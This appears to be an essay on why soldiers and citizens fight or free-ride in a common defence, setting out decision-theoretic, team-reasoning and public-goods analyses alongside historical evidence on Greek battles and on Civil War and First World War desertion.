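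When a group needs only some of its members to act, Hofstadter recommended that each member roll dice to decide whether to act. He imagined offering a billion dollars to twenty people on condition that exactly one of them sent in his name. Each should roll a twenty-sided die and send his name only if a chosen number comes up, which gives them a better than one in three chance that somebody wins. Citizens who couldn't hold a public lottery could use the same method. If each privately gave himself a 64% chance of having to fight, at least 600 would turn out more than 99% of the time.

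A citizen whose die roll assigns him to defend the walls may wonder why he shouldn't ignore it. Hofstadter answered that anyone who ignores the roll never really decided to abide by it. That may be right about the meaning of "decide", but it doesn't give the citizen a reason to go to the walls.

The comparison with arithmetic has a similar weakness. A schoolgirl can be sure that other children will get the same answer, but she can't make the answer 49 by preferring it. Perfectly rational citizens might likewise all work out that deserting is rational, desert, and regret it. To show that they would fight, Hofstadter has to assume that a rational person may choose as though the common answer depended on him, which causal decision theorists deny.

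### Resolute choice and constrained maximisation

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when something else looks better later. A citizen who is merely far-sighted foresees that he would desert if drawn and plans accordingly, while a resolute citizen decides to fight if drawn and carries out that decision.

McClennen defended this on the practical ground that people who can stick to their plans do better, at the later stage as well as the earlier one. In the lottery, this is true if a fifth of the fighters die, because a drawn citizen would rather face a 20% risk among resolute people than a 50% risk among people who can't keep a plan. If three-fifths die, the risk among resolute people rises to 60%, so this defence gives the drawn citizen no reason to fight.

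David Gauthier's version, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), concerns a person's general disposition. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him at each choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate too. If people can often tell the two types apart, they will make agreements only with constrained maximisers. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and to act like one when the time comes. A constrained maximiser who is selected to fight does so because he agreed to and expects the others to keep their word.

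Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, explains that Gauthier kept ordinary maximising for situations in which it works well. Gauthier thought people should constrain themselves when maximising separately would lead to an outcome they could improve on without making anyone worse off. He combined this with a theory of what counts as a fair agreement, but McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that the two theories are logically independent. Citizens who disagree about whether the lottery should include the old could therefore still accept Gauthier's reasons for keeping an agreement.

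A city wall is a hard case for Gauthier because the defenders can't exclude free riders from its protection. Suppose 900 citizens of the original city are constrained maximisers, and everyone can see that the other 100 are not. If the 900 fight, each of them gets 80 and each free rider gets 90. If they refuse to fight because others are free-riding, everyone gets 0. So the 900 have good reason to fight anyway, and the 100 have no reason to change, even though everyone knows they will free-ride.

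Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a more basic objection. A rich man offers someone a large prize for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make him ill for a day. The prize depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon he has no reason to drink. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument that drinking is rational because intending to drink was. If Levy is right, a citizen may have an excellent reason to resolve to fight and still have no reason to fight when he is called up. A defender of Gauthier can reply that people who reason like Levy never win the prize, since they know at midnight that they won't drink. That gives them a good reason to want to reason differently, but critics doubt that it gives them a reason to drink.

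### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people can ask "What should *we* do?" rather than only "What should I do?", and then do their part.

Sugden's example is a pair of footballers who have no time to talk. One has to pass the ball left or right, and the other has to run to meet it. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and none if they choose differently. Their coach tells them both to choose right. One player objects that right is best for him only if his teammate chooses it too, and that the coach has given his teammate no better reason to do so than he has given him. The objection is sound in standard game theory, because both choosing left is also a Nash equilibrium, but almost anyone would think the player was being obtuse.

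In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) set out the reasoning the coach expects. The members of a group all know that each of them identifies with it, that each wants what is best for it, and that one combination of actions is best. Each member therefore concludes that he should do his part in that combination. In the lottery, the best combination is for the 600 drawn citizens to fight, because 120 people would die, compared with 500 if the city surrendered. A drawn citizen who reasons as a member of the city therefore fights. He would also fight if three-fifths of the fighters would die, because 360 deaths are still fewer than 500.

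The game theorist Ken Binmore replied that anyone who solves a prisoner's dilemma in this way has produced "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, concern for the team belongs in the players' payoffs, which would make team reasoning a form of loyalty. Gold and Sugden answer with a game in which two people get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 10. If each cares only about their average payoff, these outcomes are worth 8, 6 and 5 respectively. Someone who expects the other to defect still does better to defect, because 6 is more than 5. Concern for the pair therefore makes cooperation possible, but is not enough to show that either of them should choose it.

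The same thing can happen in a loyal city. If it takes at least 600 defenders to hold the wall, a citizen who loves his neighbours but expects them to stay at home has no reason to go and die alone. If the citizens all think of themselves as a team, they can see that the best plan is to hold the wall.

Bacharach thought that people see a situation either as a problem for "me" or as a problem for "us", much as they see a well-known drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. But he did not claim that anyone ought to identify with a particular group. His theory therefore explains how a citizen who already thinks of the city as "us" can conclude that he should help defend its wall, but it gives other citizens no reason to start thinking that way.

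Gold and Sugden report that between 40% and 50% of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. In *Team reasoning*, Colman and Gold (2017) find team reasoning a compelling explanation for this. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory, people who play a series of these games against changing opponents tend to start by cooperating and learn to defect. Bacharach explained this shift by suggesting that people who begin by thinking as a team change their outlook to protect themselves after meeting players who don't think that way. The entry's best example of team-centred choice is soldiers, who will often take extraordinary risks for their comrades or a threatened home town, but are harder to persuade to die for their country.

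### How alike the citizens have to be

Real people's choices are much less closely linked than those of superrational citizens, so it matters how strong the link has to be. In the original city, each extra fighter is worth 0.1 to every citizen. A citizen who treats his own choice as evidence about the others will fight if he thinks each of them is about 10 percentage points more likely to fight when he does. This is almost the same as the weight of 0.099 that a loyal citizen had to give to his neighbours' welfare.

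Hofstadter wrote that "to sample yourself is to sample the field", and this is a powerful argument for someone who knows nothing else about the field. Suppose a citizen thinks every possible proportion of people willing to fight is equally likely. If he counts his own choice as one observation, he should give each of the others a two in three chance of fighting if he fights and a one in three chance if he doesn't, a difference of 33 percentage points.

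But he learns less from his own choice as he learns more about other people. After he has seen seven neighbours choose, his own choice shifts his estimate by 10 points, which is barely enough. After eight, it shifts the estimate by 9 points, which is too little. A man in a line of battle has seen far more than eight people choose, so his own choice would not shift his estimate enough.

The policy view doesn't depend in this way on what he has observed. It requires enough people to decide by the same reasoning, so that when he chooses a policy he is in effect choosing for all of them. In the city, more than 100 people, including him, must reason this way. If each fighter's effect shrinks in proportion to the population, the number needed grows in proportion too, so a country of a million would need more than 100,000 such people.

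Hofstadter's own experiments suggest that few people reason like this. He invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma with one another for money and told them that they were all about equally bright. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all the others. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. The defectors included Robert Axelrod, who had studied repeated games. A husband and wife made opposite choices. One friend cooperated because of a coin toss, and another because he didn't want an international magazine to call him a defector.

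Hofstadter also tried a much larger group, offering his readers a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Each person could enter as many times as he liked by writing a number on a postcard. The same column had explained why superrational people would use a die to decide whether to enter. More than 2,000 people replied, and some wrote numbers so large that the prize shrank to practically nothing. This was a harsher test of cooperation than most war efforts, because one greedy reader could ruin it for everybody. Most readers who rolled a die and stayed out would also have left no record, though a few wrote to tell him.

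People seem more likely to cooperate with those they see as similar to themselves. In an experiment by the psychologist Ilan Fischer with 215 students, those led to see the other player as similar cooperated 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those led to see the other player as different. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's hope that a shared upbringing could make citizens' decisions more alike, though the students played in pairs and were not risking their lives.

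### Reading one another's intentions

Gauthier's argument and Yudkowsky's AIs both depend on people being able to tell who will keep an agreement. Game theorists have studied what would happen if everyone could, using a model that Moshe Tennenholtz named "program equilibrium" in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. If every program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, nobody gains by submitting a different one, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. With 1,000 players, though, a single different program would make all the others defect and end the defence, just as one absentee did under the citizens' severe rule for repeated campaigns.

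Human intentions are much harder to read, and a man who plans to run has good reason to look brave. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, examined how well people would have to read one another for Gauthier's argument to work, allowing for the chance that a cooperator is exploited by accident. The argument may show that a newcomer does well to become a constrained maximiser among people who follow fixed rules, but Franssen found that it doesn't show this when all the others are choosing their dispositions strategically too.

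Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled a story, from Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, about American bomber pilots in the Second World War. The pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their quota of missions. They could supposedly have raised it to one in two by drawing straws for who would fly one-way missions, carrying extra bombs in place of the fuel for the return flight. They refused, partly because they suspected, understandably, that the men who drew the short straws would back out. Other commenters doubted the arithmetic, since the one in four chance covered a whole series of flights.

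Bacharach explained how people could cooperate without being able to tell how the others are thinking. Gold and Sugden call this circumspect team reasoning. Each team reasoner needs only a shared estimate of how likely anyone else is to think as a member of the team. He then does his part in the plan that is best given that some people won't do theirs. In Gold and Sugden's game with averages of 8, 6 and 5, the best plan is to cooperate if the chance that another person is a team reasoner is above 50%.

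In a large group, the decision to fight can be very sensitive to this estimate. Suppose again that 600 defenders can hold the wall and 599 can't, and that survival is worth 100 to each citizen and fighting costs each fighter 10. Team reasoners should fight if the chance that each citizen is a team reasoner is above about 58%. At 55% they would almost certainly be too few, and at 65% they would almost certainly succeed. A small error in estimating this chance could therefore lead them to die without saving the city, or to abandon a city they could have saved.

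### Penalties agreed in advance

If citizens don't trust one another's intentions, they can adopt Yudkowsky's proposal to shoot deserters. With the lottery's original numbers, a drawn citizen is better off staying if deserters have at least a 20% chance of execution. Everyone votes for this policy before the draw because it reduces their risk from 50% to 12%.

By then, however, the argument relies on coercion again. A citizen chosen by lot who stays because he might be shot is following causal decision theory, and so is one who votes for the penalty because it will make others stay. The second-order free-rider problem also returns, since someone has to carry out the executions. Yudkowsky can reply that citizens who mostly keep agreements for the sake of keeping them would need fewer executioners, and could trust those executioners to do their job.

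He can also say that, under his theory, the legitimate penalties are those that people would choose before they knew whom the draw would pick. But citizens may know enough about themselves to disagree even then. A rich man who could buy his safety might face only a 10% risk under surrender, so he would vote against a lottery that exposed him to 12%. If the majority includes him in the lottery anyway, he is in much the same position as the draftees whom Yudkowsky defends.

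### The valley of partial rationality

In a further objection, a commenter accepted that perfectly rational people could defend themselves, but suggested that a community's fighting ability may fall as it becomes more rational and recover only when it becomes very rational. The commenter thought that today's most rational societies are not yet rational enough for this recovery, and that a country with the values and rationality of twenty-first-century Harvard would probably lose to one with those of thirteenth-century Mongolia, all else being equal.

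Hofstadter called one way this could happen "reverberant doubt". Twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. It seems obvious that nobody should press, until each person realises that somebody might waver and that the others, having realised this too, are more likely to press. Holding back pays only if each of the others is at least 89% likely to do so. With 1,000 people the figure is 99.8%. Hofstadter thought that "amiable slowpokes" might do better here than sharp logicians, who would see the danger sooner. Soldiers who quickly work out why their comrades might run could likewise do worse than slower ones.

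Someone replied to the commenter that the valley was plausible but far from obvious. Slightly more rational people can abandon customs that worked well for reasons they hadn't understood, but much more rational people may see the value of those customs and solve the remaining coordination problems. More rational societies also tend to have better science and richer economies, and democracies can arm working-class soldiers without the fear that aristocracies had of arming their peasants. Neither side offered systematic evidence. The comparison with Mongolia also leaves out much of what the reply relies on. It holds everything except values and rationality equal, but a society's wealth and weapons depend partly on how well its people reason.

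## Whether battle is a prisoner's dilemma at all

The four answers have mostly been tested on a city where each fighter raises the chance of survival by the same 0.1 percentage points and a citizen who stays away is as safe as anyone else. The prisoner's dilemma depends on both assumptions. If the wall needs a certain number of defenders, the last man needed decides whether the city survives, and his own safety depends on that too. If men who run are more likely to die than men who stay, a selfish man has no reason to run. So a citizen who cares only about himself, fears no punishment and will never see his neighbours again may still do best to fight.

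### A wall that needs 600 defenders

Suppose the city is certain to hold if at least 600 citizens fight and certain to fall if fewer do. As before, survival is worth 100 to each citizen, and fighting leaves each fighter worse off by 10.

| Other citizens who fight | Result for a citizen who fights | Result for a citizen who stays home |
|---|---|---|
| 598 or fewer | −10 | 0 |
| Exactly 599 | 90 | 0 |
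| 600 or more | 90 | 100 |

Staying home is no longer always better, because a citizen who knows that exactly 599 others will fight gains 90 by joining them. Unless people choose at random, there are now two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody fights, because anyone who fought alone would lose 10. In the other, exactly 600 fight. Any of them who left would drop from 90 to 0, and anyone at home who joined would drop from 100 to 90.

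The citizens therefore have to settle who the 600 are. They all want somebody to hold the wall, but each would rather be one of the 400 at home. Suppose they declare their choices publicly, one after another, and can't change them. The first 400 can safely refuse, because each of the last 600 will then have to fight or lose the city. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, finds a similar advantage in a two-person model, where whoever moves first can sometimes leave all the work to the other. Rich families who leave for the country at the first rumour of war may likewise be moving first and leaving the defence to others.

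A published list of 600 names would solve the problem without any penalty. A man on the list who trusts the others to come is better off coming too, which was not true in the original city even after a unanimous vote to fight. But he fights only if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all 599 others will turn up. If they decide independently, each must be at least 99.6% likely to come. A sensible commander would call up some spare men, but this brings back free-riding, because if 610 men turn up, any one of them can go home without endangering the city.

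Without a list, the threshold helps very little. If each of the other 999 citizens has a 60% chance of fighting, there is only a 2.6% chance that exactly 599 will. Fighting is then worth 2.6 to a selfish citizen, much more than the 0.1 of the original example but still far less than 10.

Real battles are also less predictable than this. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review formulas for the chance that one side beats another. In the most common one, a side of strength *G*₁ beats a side of strength *G*₂ with probability

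*G*₁ᵐ/(*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ),

where *m* measures how decisive a difference in strength is. Suppose 600 citizens face 600 equally good attackers. If *m* is 1, the last defender adds about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of winning. For him to gain 10 by fighting, *m* would have to be about 240, and 606 defenders would then beat 600 attackers 92% of the time. Hardly any battle can be that predictable.

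But in a small fight, where six defenders face six attackers on one stretch of wall and the city will fall if that stretch does, an *m* of about 2.2 is enough to make the sixth man's effort worthwhile. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these formulas from real wars, so nobody can say how common such cases are. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a threshold gives selfish men a reason to fight mainly where a few of them hold something everyone depends on.

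### Why a whole line can stand or run

These examples all assume that a man who slips away is perfectly safe as long as the others hold. That assumption is least plausible in a line of battle, where he may have to turn his back on an enemy a few feet away. Suppose the numbers below measure how bad each outcome is for a soldier, counting danger and anything else he minds.

| | The others stand | The others run |
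|---|---|---|
| He stands | 10 | 80 |
| He runs | 15 | 40 |

The soldier does better to stand if the others stand and to run if they run. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which everyone stands and another in which everyone runs. Every soldier prefers the first, so they have no quarrel over who gets to stay at home, unlike the 600. But they may still end up in the second if they misjudge one another.

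They can do so quite easily. If *p* is the soldier's estimate of the chance that the line will hold, he expects to lose 80 − 70*p* by standing and 40 − 25*p* by running. He stands only if *p* is above 40/(40 + 5), or about 89%. He has to be that sure of his comrades because he loses 40 more by standing than by running if the line breaks, and only 5 more by running than by standing if it holds.

An army can therefore rout without any change in its own strength or the enemy's. If a cloud of dust behind the line lowers everyone's estimate from 95% to 85%, they all run, and each turns out to have been right to do so. A false rumour that help has arrived can keep the same soldiers from running.

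The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes brave soldiers who flee only because they expect the others to flee, which makes their situation an assurance game. The soldier at Delium runs whichever side is going to win, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia's discussion conflates the two, but they need different remedies. Seeing that the others are staying may be enough to keep a soldier in an assurance game from fleeing, but in a prisoner's dilemma the consequences of staying or fleeing have to change.

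Friedman cites the French military theorist Ardant du Picq, who thought that a charging column hardly ever collides with a line. Either the attackers stop because they expect the line to hold, or the defenders run because they expect the column to keep coming. Something like this happened at Coronea in 394 BC. According to *Casualties in Hoplite Battles* (Krentz 1985), the men of Argos, who were part of the army facing the Spartans, fled before they had come to blows with the Spartan king's troops.

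### Drill, standards and officers

Drill teaches men to handle their weapons and also gives each of them evidence about the others. A soldier who has repeatedly seen his neighbours hold their places on a parade ground has some reason to expect them to do it again, though he can't learn there how they behave when people are trying to kill them. Laboratory experiments on coordination, which Sheremeta (2011) reviews in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, lend some support to this idea. Groups often fail to coordinate on the outcome that is best for all of them, and researchers have tried to help by letting people talk beforehand, keeping the same people together, and starting with small groups that slowly grow. Armies do all three when they train squads and then combine them into larger units.

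Men can also learn to trust each other outside the army. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series on a military historian's blog, describes a long dispute about the hoplites, Greek heavy infantry who fought in close lines with spear and shield. Older Prussian scholars assumed that hoplites drilled. Victor Davis Hanson seems to assume that they didn't, and stresses the civilian ties between men from the same subdivision of a city. Either drill or civilian ties could have given a hoplite the confidence he needed in the men beside him.

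Each man in the line can see that the standard is still up, and knows that the others can see it too. Friedman retells a story from *Njal's Saga* about Sigurd, the ruler of Orkney, who had a raven banner. His army would always advance while it flew, but whoever carried it would die. At the battle of Clontarf in 1014, two men died carrying it and a third refused to take it. Sigurd tied it around his waist and led the advance until he died as well. Nobody would pick it up after that, and the battle was lost. Friedman concludes that even a Viking army had only three men willing to give their lives for victory. But in the saga, which was written long afterwards, a whole army also advances behind the banner and gives up without it. That looks more like an assurance game, since the men who wouldn't carry the banner were willing to follow it.

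Officers who stay in view do a similar job, since a man can check that his captain is still there more easily than he can check on 600 others. But the captain's visibility can also do harm, because everyone will see if he falls.

Punishment also reduces how sure a man must be that the others will stand. If a man who runs from a line that holds faces a penalty of 35, running alone costs him 50, and he needs to be only 50% sure of the others instead of 89%. His neighbours face the same penalty, so it can also hold the line together by making him less worried that they will run. Friedman suggests that bright uniforms helped too, by making it harder for fugitives to hide from a victorious enemy. If uniforms raised the cost of running with everyone from 40 to 60, a man facing no penalty would need to be 80% sure that the line would hold, instead of 89%, though the uniforms would also make a rout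 bloodier.

How often soldiers reconsider whether to keep fighting may depend on how often the fighting pauses. ACOUP's *Intermission* describes a dispute over whether heavy infantry, once they met, fought continuously or in bursts. If there were lulls, each one gave the men a chance to look around and change their minds.

### When men died in battle

Krentz collected casualty figures for set-piece battles between Greek armies from 472 to 371 BC. The winners lost about 5% of their men on average and the losers about 14%. At Delium, for example, the Boeotians lost nearly 500 of their 7,000 hoplites and the Athenians nearly 1,000 of theirs. Some of the army sizes are estimates, and Krentz thinks some of the ancient totals are unreliable, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

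The usual explanation is that most of the losing side's extra deaths came after it broke. Outside Syracuse in 415 BC, there was a thunderstorm during the battle and the Syracusan cavalry kept the Athenians from pursuing. The defeated Syracusans lost only about 5% of their men. In other battles too, Greek armies rarely chased a beaten enemy far, partly because they feared a counter-attack once they had scattered. Krentz thinks this is why the losers seldom lost more than a fifth of their men.

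These figures support one part of the assurance table, that running with everyone is worse than standing with everyone, but they give less support to the rest. The 14% includes men who died where they stood as well as men who died running, so it doesn't show whether standing or running was safer once the line had broken. A hoplite who slipped away early from an army that went on to win would have escaped some of the 5% risk that his comrades faced. If he cared only about staying alive, he may well have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

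A man's own side, more than the enemy's spears, probably made running from a winning army a bad choice. A man in the front rank had several ranks behind him, so he could hardly leave before they did. Crowley (2020), in *Surviving Defeat*, also notes that Greeks expected a hoplite to keep his place, that flight brought disgrace and that leaving the line was an offence. Law and reputation may therefore have supplied the 5 that separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. If so, coercion and repeated dealings did not have to outweigh the whole danger of battle, but only to make running slightly worse than staying when the line held.

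Once the line had broken, a man who didn't run could try to surrender, but Crowley finds that the victor could refuse. Some of the Thebans who tried to surrender to the Persians at Thermopylae died before the Persians accepted. In Sicily in 413 BC, the Syracusans and their allies slaughtered an Athenian force at a river crossing until its general gave himself up and the Spartan commander ordered them to take prisoners. Surrender could be much safer in early modern Europe. At Naseby in 1645, the defeated English Royalists lost roughly 1,000 dead and several times as many prisoners. If surrender mainly helps men who stay where they are, it makes standing less risky. If it reduced a man's loss from 80 to 60 when he stands and the others run, he would need to be only 80% sure that his comrades would stand, instead of 89%. If it helped men who ran just as much, it would not affect his choice.

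Guns changed the choice again by making it safer to hide. Friedman points out that hiding from spearmen is useless, because one of them will eventually walk over and kill you. In a firefight from fixed positions, though, a man can lie in a hole without shooting, and if enough of his comrades keep firing, the enemy may never reach him. Running across open ground is dangerous, but hiding is fairly safe, so a firefight can be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than an ancient battle was.

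### Walls, masses of men and single weapons

The number of people a defence needs affects free-riding as much as the danger does. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine to produce a public good. Varian explains them with a city wall. Under *summation*, the wall's strength depends on its builders' total effort. Under the *weakest-link* rule, it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under the *best-shot* rule, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

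Massed troops are roughly a summation good, since one man can make up for another. A wall whose guards each watch one stretch is a weakest-link good, because the enemy can come in wherever a guard is asleep. A single decisive weapon is a best-shot good. If one good catapult can destroy the besiegers' only siege tower, a second adds nothing.

When people can only fight or stay at home, the weakest-link and best-shot rules are extreme versions of the 600-man threshold, with the number of fighters required set at everyone for weakest-link and at one for best-shot.

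Selfish people have no reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who does less than the others lowers his own protection too. They also have no reason to do more than the least that anyone else does. Brooks gives a simple two-person version in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each person gives up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. Each therefore gains 1 if both contribute, while a lone contributor loses 1. Both contributing and neither contributing are equilibria, so this is another assurance game. When people can choose how much to do, any matching level of effort can be an equilibrium, up to the most that the least willing person would give. Hirshleifer (1985) expected people to settle at the top of that range in *From weakest-link to best-shot*.

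In Varian's model, identical people can reach the best level of a weakest-link good whatever the size of their group. But if some find the work harder than others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard, and the defence is only as good as that person's effort.

Best-shot goods attract the most free-riding. Suppose one volunteer can save the city, at a loss of 10 to himself, and survival is again worth 100. Anyone would volunteer if he were sure that nobody else would. If two people each volunteer with the same probability, and neither can do better by changing it, that probability is 90%, and there is a 1% chance that nobody volunteers. With 1,000 people, the probability falls to about 0.2% each, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises to about 10%. Naming one person in advance solves the problem, as long as he believes nobody will step in for him.

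Experiments broadly support these predictions. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that their results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three types. In Sheremeta's experiment, 108 students formed groups of three, which competed for a prize worth 60 to each group's strong player and 30 to each of its two weak players. Theory predicted that the weak players would contribute nothing under the summation or best-shot rule, while under the weakest-link rule everyone could do best by contributing 7.5.

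| Rule | Strong players | Weak players |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Contributed 18.9 on average | Contributed something about 70% of the time |
| Best-shot | Usually made the group's largest contribution | Contributed something 28% of the time |
| Weakest-link | Contributed 7.7 on average | Contributed 7 on average |

The weak players free-rode heavily under the best-shot rule, as predicted. Under summation, the rule that best matches the original city, they free-rode far less than predicted. Sheremeta thinks they may have contributed because they identified with their group. Under the weakest-link rule, hardly anyone free-rode, but the lowest contribution in each group averaged only 4.8, so much of what the others gave was wasted.

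Sheremeta also matched an ordinary group against one whose strong player valued the prize at 90 and whose weak players valued it at 15. The second group won more often under best-shot and less often under the other two rules. Similarly, a city might do well to give a brilliant engineer whatever he wants for his catapult, but one committed defender can't hold a long wall if most of the other guards are indifferent.

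Brooks objects that many supposed weakest-link goods aren't weakest-link goods, because people can protect themselves separately. Hirshleifer's own example was an island ringed by dykes, where the sea comes in over the lowest. Brooks imagines two people who each own half of a square island. Each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square, but either could enclose his own half by building a third side across the middle. He would then stay dry whatever his neighbour did. Protecting the halves separately would be wasteful, since it takes five sides of dyke instead of the four needed to protect the whole island. Similarly, a rich family with a fortified tower in a city has less reason to worry about the weakest stretch of the city wall, and so less reason to guard its own stretch.

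### Telling the games apart in a real army

A sudden rout can happen in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Selfish men kept in place by fear of punishment can also run all at once when they expect a defeat that would leave nobody able to punish them. The fate of the few who left an army that held would be better evidence. If they usually did better than the men who stayed, even counting punishment and disgrace, the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, but if they usually did worse, it was in each man's interest to stand as long as he trusted the others to do so.

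Another test is how believable news of reinforcements affects soldiers' willingness to fight. In the original city, where each fighter adds the same amount, the news should make no difference to a selfish man. If the wall needs 600 defenders and he thinks it now has more, he should slip away. In an assurance game, he should become more willing to stand. The news can also raise morale in other ways, so the clearest evidence would be soldiers who shirked more when they felt safe.

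Friedman offers a possible experiment. His hobby is mock medieval combat, where being "killed" means at worst a bruise, so everyone is brave and nobody runs away. He once fought in a tournament that gave points only to the winning side, with the most going to its uninjured fighters. Each man had a reason to help his side win, but also a reason to stay at the rear while others took the blows. If organisers also deducted points from anyone who left a line that held, they could see whether the fighters began to watch one another more closely.

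Friedman also reports a study of American soldiers in the Second World War in which the men with the Browning Automatic Rifle, a much more powerful weapon than an ordinary rifle, were the most likely to fire. He thinks they fired because their choice was more likely to decide whether the enemy overran their position. That would fit a small fight with a sharp threshold. But he doesn't name the study, and commanders may have given the weapon to their keenest men.

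The parts of a war effort probably belong to different games.

| Part of the war effort | Closest game | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Paying taxes | Prisoner's dilemma: one household's share hardly matters | Collectors and penalties |
| Hoarding food to sell at a high price | Prisoner's dilemma | Price controls and searches |
| Hoarding food for fear that others will | Assurance game | Rationing, or a full granary that people can see |
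| Guarding one stretch of wall | Weakest-link good | A clear standard and regular inspection |
| Standing in a close line | Assurance game, if running from a line that holds is bad enough | Drill, standards, officers in view |
| Firing from cover | Often a prisoner's dilemma | Small teams who can see each other |
| Building a decisive weapon | Best-shot good | Giving the job to one person or workshop |

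Varian's model supports the standard for guards. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a court can get the right amount of effort by making the person who could have prevented a failure at the lowest cost pay for everyone's losses. This generally doesn't work when security depends on the weakest link, so the court has to set a level of care and penalise only those who fall below it. Every guard then also knows which level the others will aim for.

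Hoarding is the hardest to classify because people do it for different reasons. A merchant may hide grain to sell it later at a higher price, while a frightened mother may hide it only because she fears there will be none left. Showing people a full granary could persuade the mother to return her grain to the common store, but it would persuade the merchant only if it convinced him that the price was about to fall.

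## What keeps soldiers fighting and civilians contributing: the historical evidence

Armies and governments have kept records of people who risked far more than anyone does in a mock battle. Although these records rarely show why a man fought, they do show who ran away and in what circumstances, so researchers can check whether punishment, comradeship or belief in a cause made a difference.

### Union soldiers with little to fear from deserting

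About 200,000 men deserted from the Union Army during the American Civil War. The army caught 80,000 of them and executed 147, so a deserter had less than a one in a thousand chance of execution. Staying was far more dangerous, since about 14% of the men in an average company died, many of them from disease. Pay was low and often arrived late. Yet about nine in ten soldiers never deserted, and half of those whose three-year terms ended re-enlisted.

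In *Cowards and Heroes*, the economists Costa and Kahn (2003) studied what kept soldiers from deserting, using the service records of more than 31,000 white soldiers in 303 infantry companies. A company had about 100 men, usually from the same area, but some companies were much more mixed than others. Costa and Kahn measured the mix by the chance that two men picked at random from a company had different birthplaces or occupations, and by how widely the men's ages varied. They followed each soldier from the day he joined until he deserted or left the company in some other way. The table shows the share of men who would have deserted in various circumstances, according to the model in the 2001 version of the paper.

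| Circumstances | Predicted share who desert |
|---|---|
| As they actually were | 9.4% |
| Everyone in a company has the same birthplace | 7.8% |
| Everyone in a company has the same type of occupation | 4.7% |
| Everyone in a company is the same age | 4.2% |
| All three | 1.6% |
| Everyone volunteered in 1861 from a county as keen on Lincoln as the keenest | 5.4% |
| No deaths in the company, and the Union wins every major battle | 6.0% |

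On these figures, the company a man served in mattered more than his politics or the news from the front. But the comparison favours similarity within companies, because it relies on hypothetical companies unlike any in the army. A company of men who were all the same age would be almost nine standard deviations from the average, whereas one county did give Lincoln 86.6% of its vote. The gap is narrower for more realistic changes. Other things being equal, men in a company one standard deviation more mixed in occupation than average deserted at about a 25% higher rate. Men who joined in 1863 deserted at more than twice the rate of those who joined in 1861, though the late recruits may have differed in ways other than their beliefs.

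Costa and Kahn later wrote a book extending the work to 41,000 soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, they estimated that group loyalty did twice as much as ideology to prevent desertion, and six times as much as the popularity of a unit's leaders. One company of neighbours and relatives from Worcester County, Massachusetts, had no deserters despite heavy fighting. A more mixed company from New York, which included paid substitutes, lost 16% of its men to desertion.

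It is less clear why likeness helped. Men may have cared more about comrades who resembled them. But they also wrote home about one another in uncensored letters, so a coward could expect his neighbours to hear about him. This is closer to how the Turkana shame and punish cowards. The evidence is mixed. Having a brother, father or son in the company did not make a man less likely to desert, which counts against affection as the only explanation, though relatives may have found it easier to desert together. But in Confederate prison camps, men captured with ten or more comrades were more likely to survive. Friends nursed one another and shared food, which is hard to explain by fear of gossip at home.

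Soldiers from similar backgrounds aren't always less likely to desert. Costa and Kahn cite the sociologist Peter Bearman, who found that among Confederate soldiers from North Carolina, companies whose men came from the same locality had high desertion rates. Men loyal to their neighbours may decide together that they are needed more at home than in the army. In the Union Army, too, labourers were more likely to desert if their company contained many other labourers, although Irishmen were less likely to desert if at least half their company was Irish.

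### What British executions achieved

The British Army of the First World War caught far more of its deserters. An estimated 55,000 men left, and the army held about 44,000 trials for desertion or absence. Military police usually found an absentee within two weeks. Only about 1% of soldiers deserted. Senior officers were convinced that discipline depended on the firing squad, and courts martial passed more than 3,000 death sentences.

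In *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?*, the economist Chen (2025) tested the officers' belief. The army carried out only about 12% of the death sentences and commuted the rest. Soldiers heard about the executions, which often took place in front of the condemned man's battalion, but hardly ever about the commutations. In a longer working paper, Chen finds that the choice of whom to execute was close to random. It was not predicted by a man's rank, his age, whether he was Irish, or his unit's casualties or record of desertion. Chen could therefore compare how soon another soldier in the same division went absent after an execution and after a commutation.

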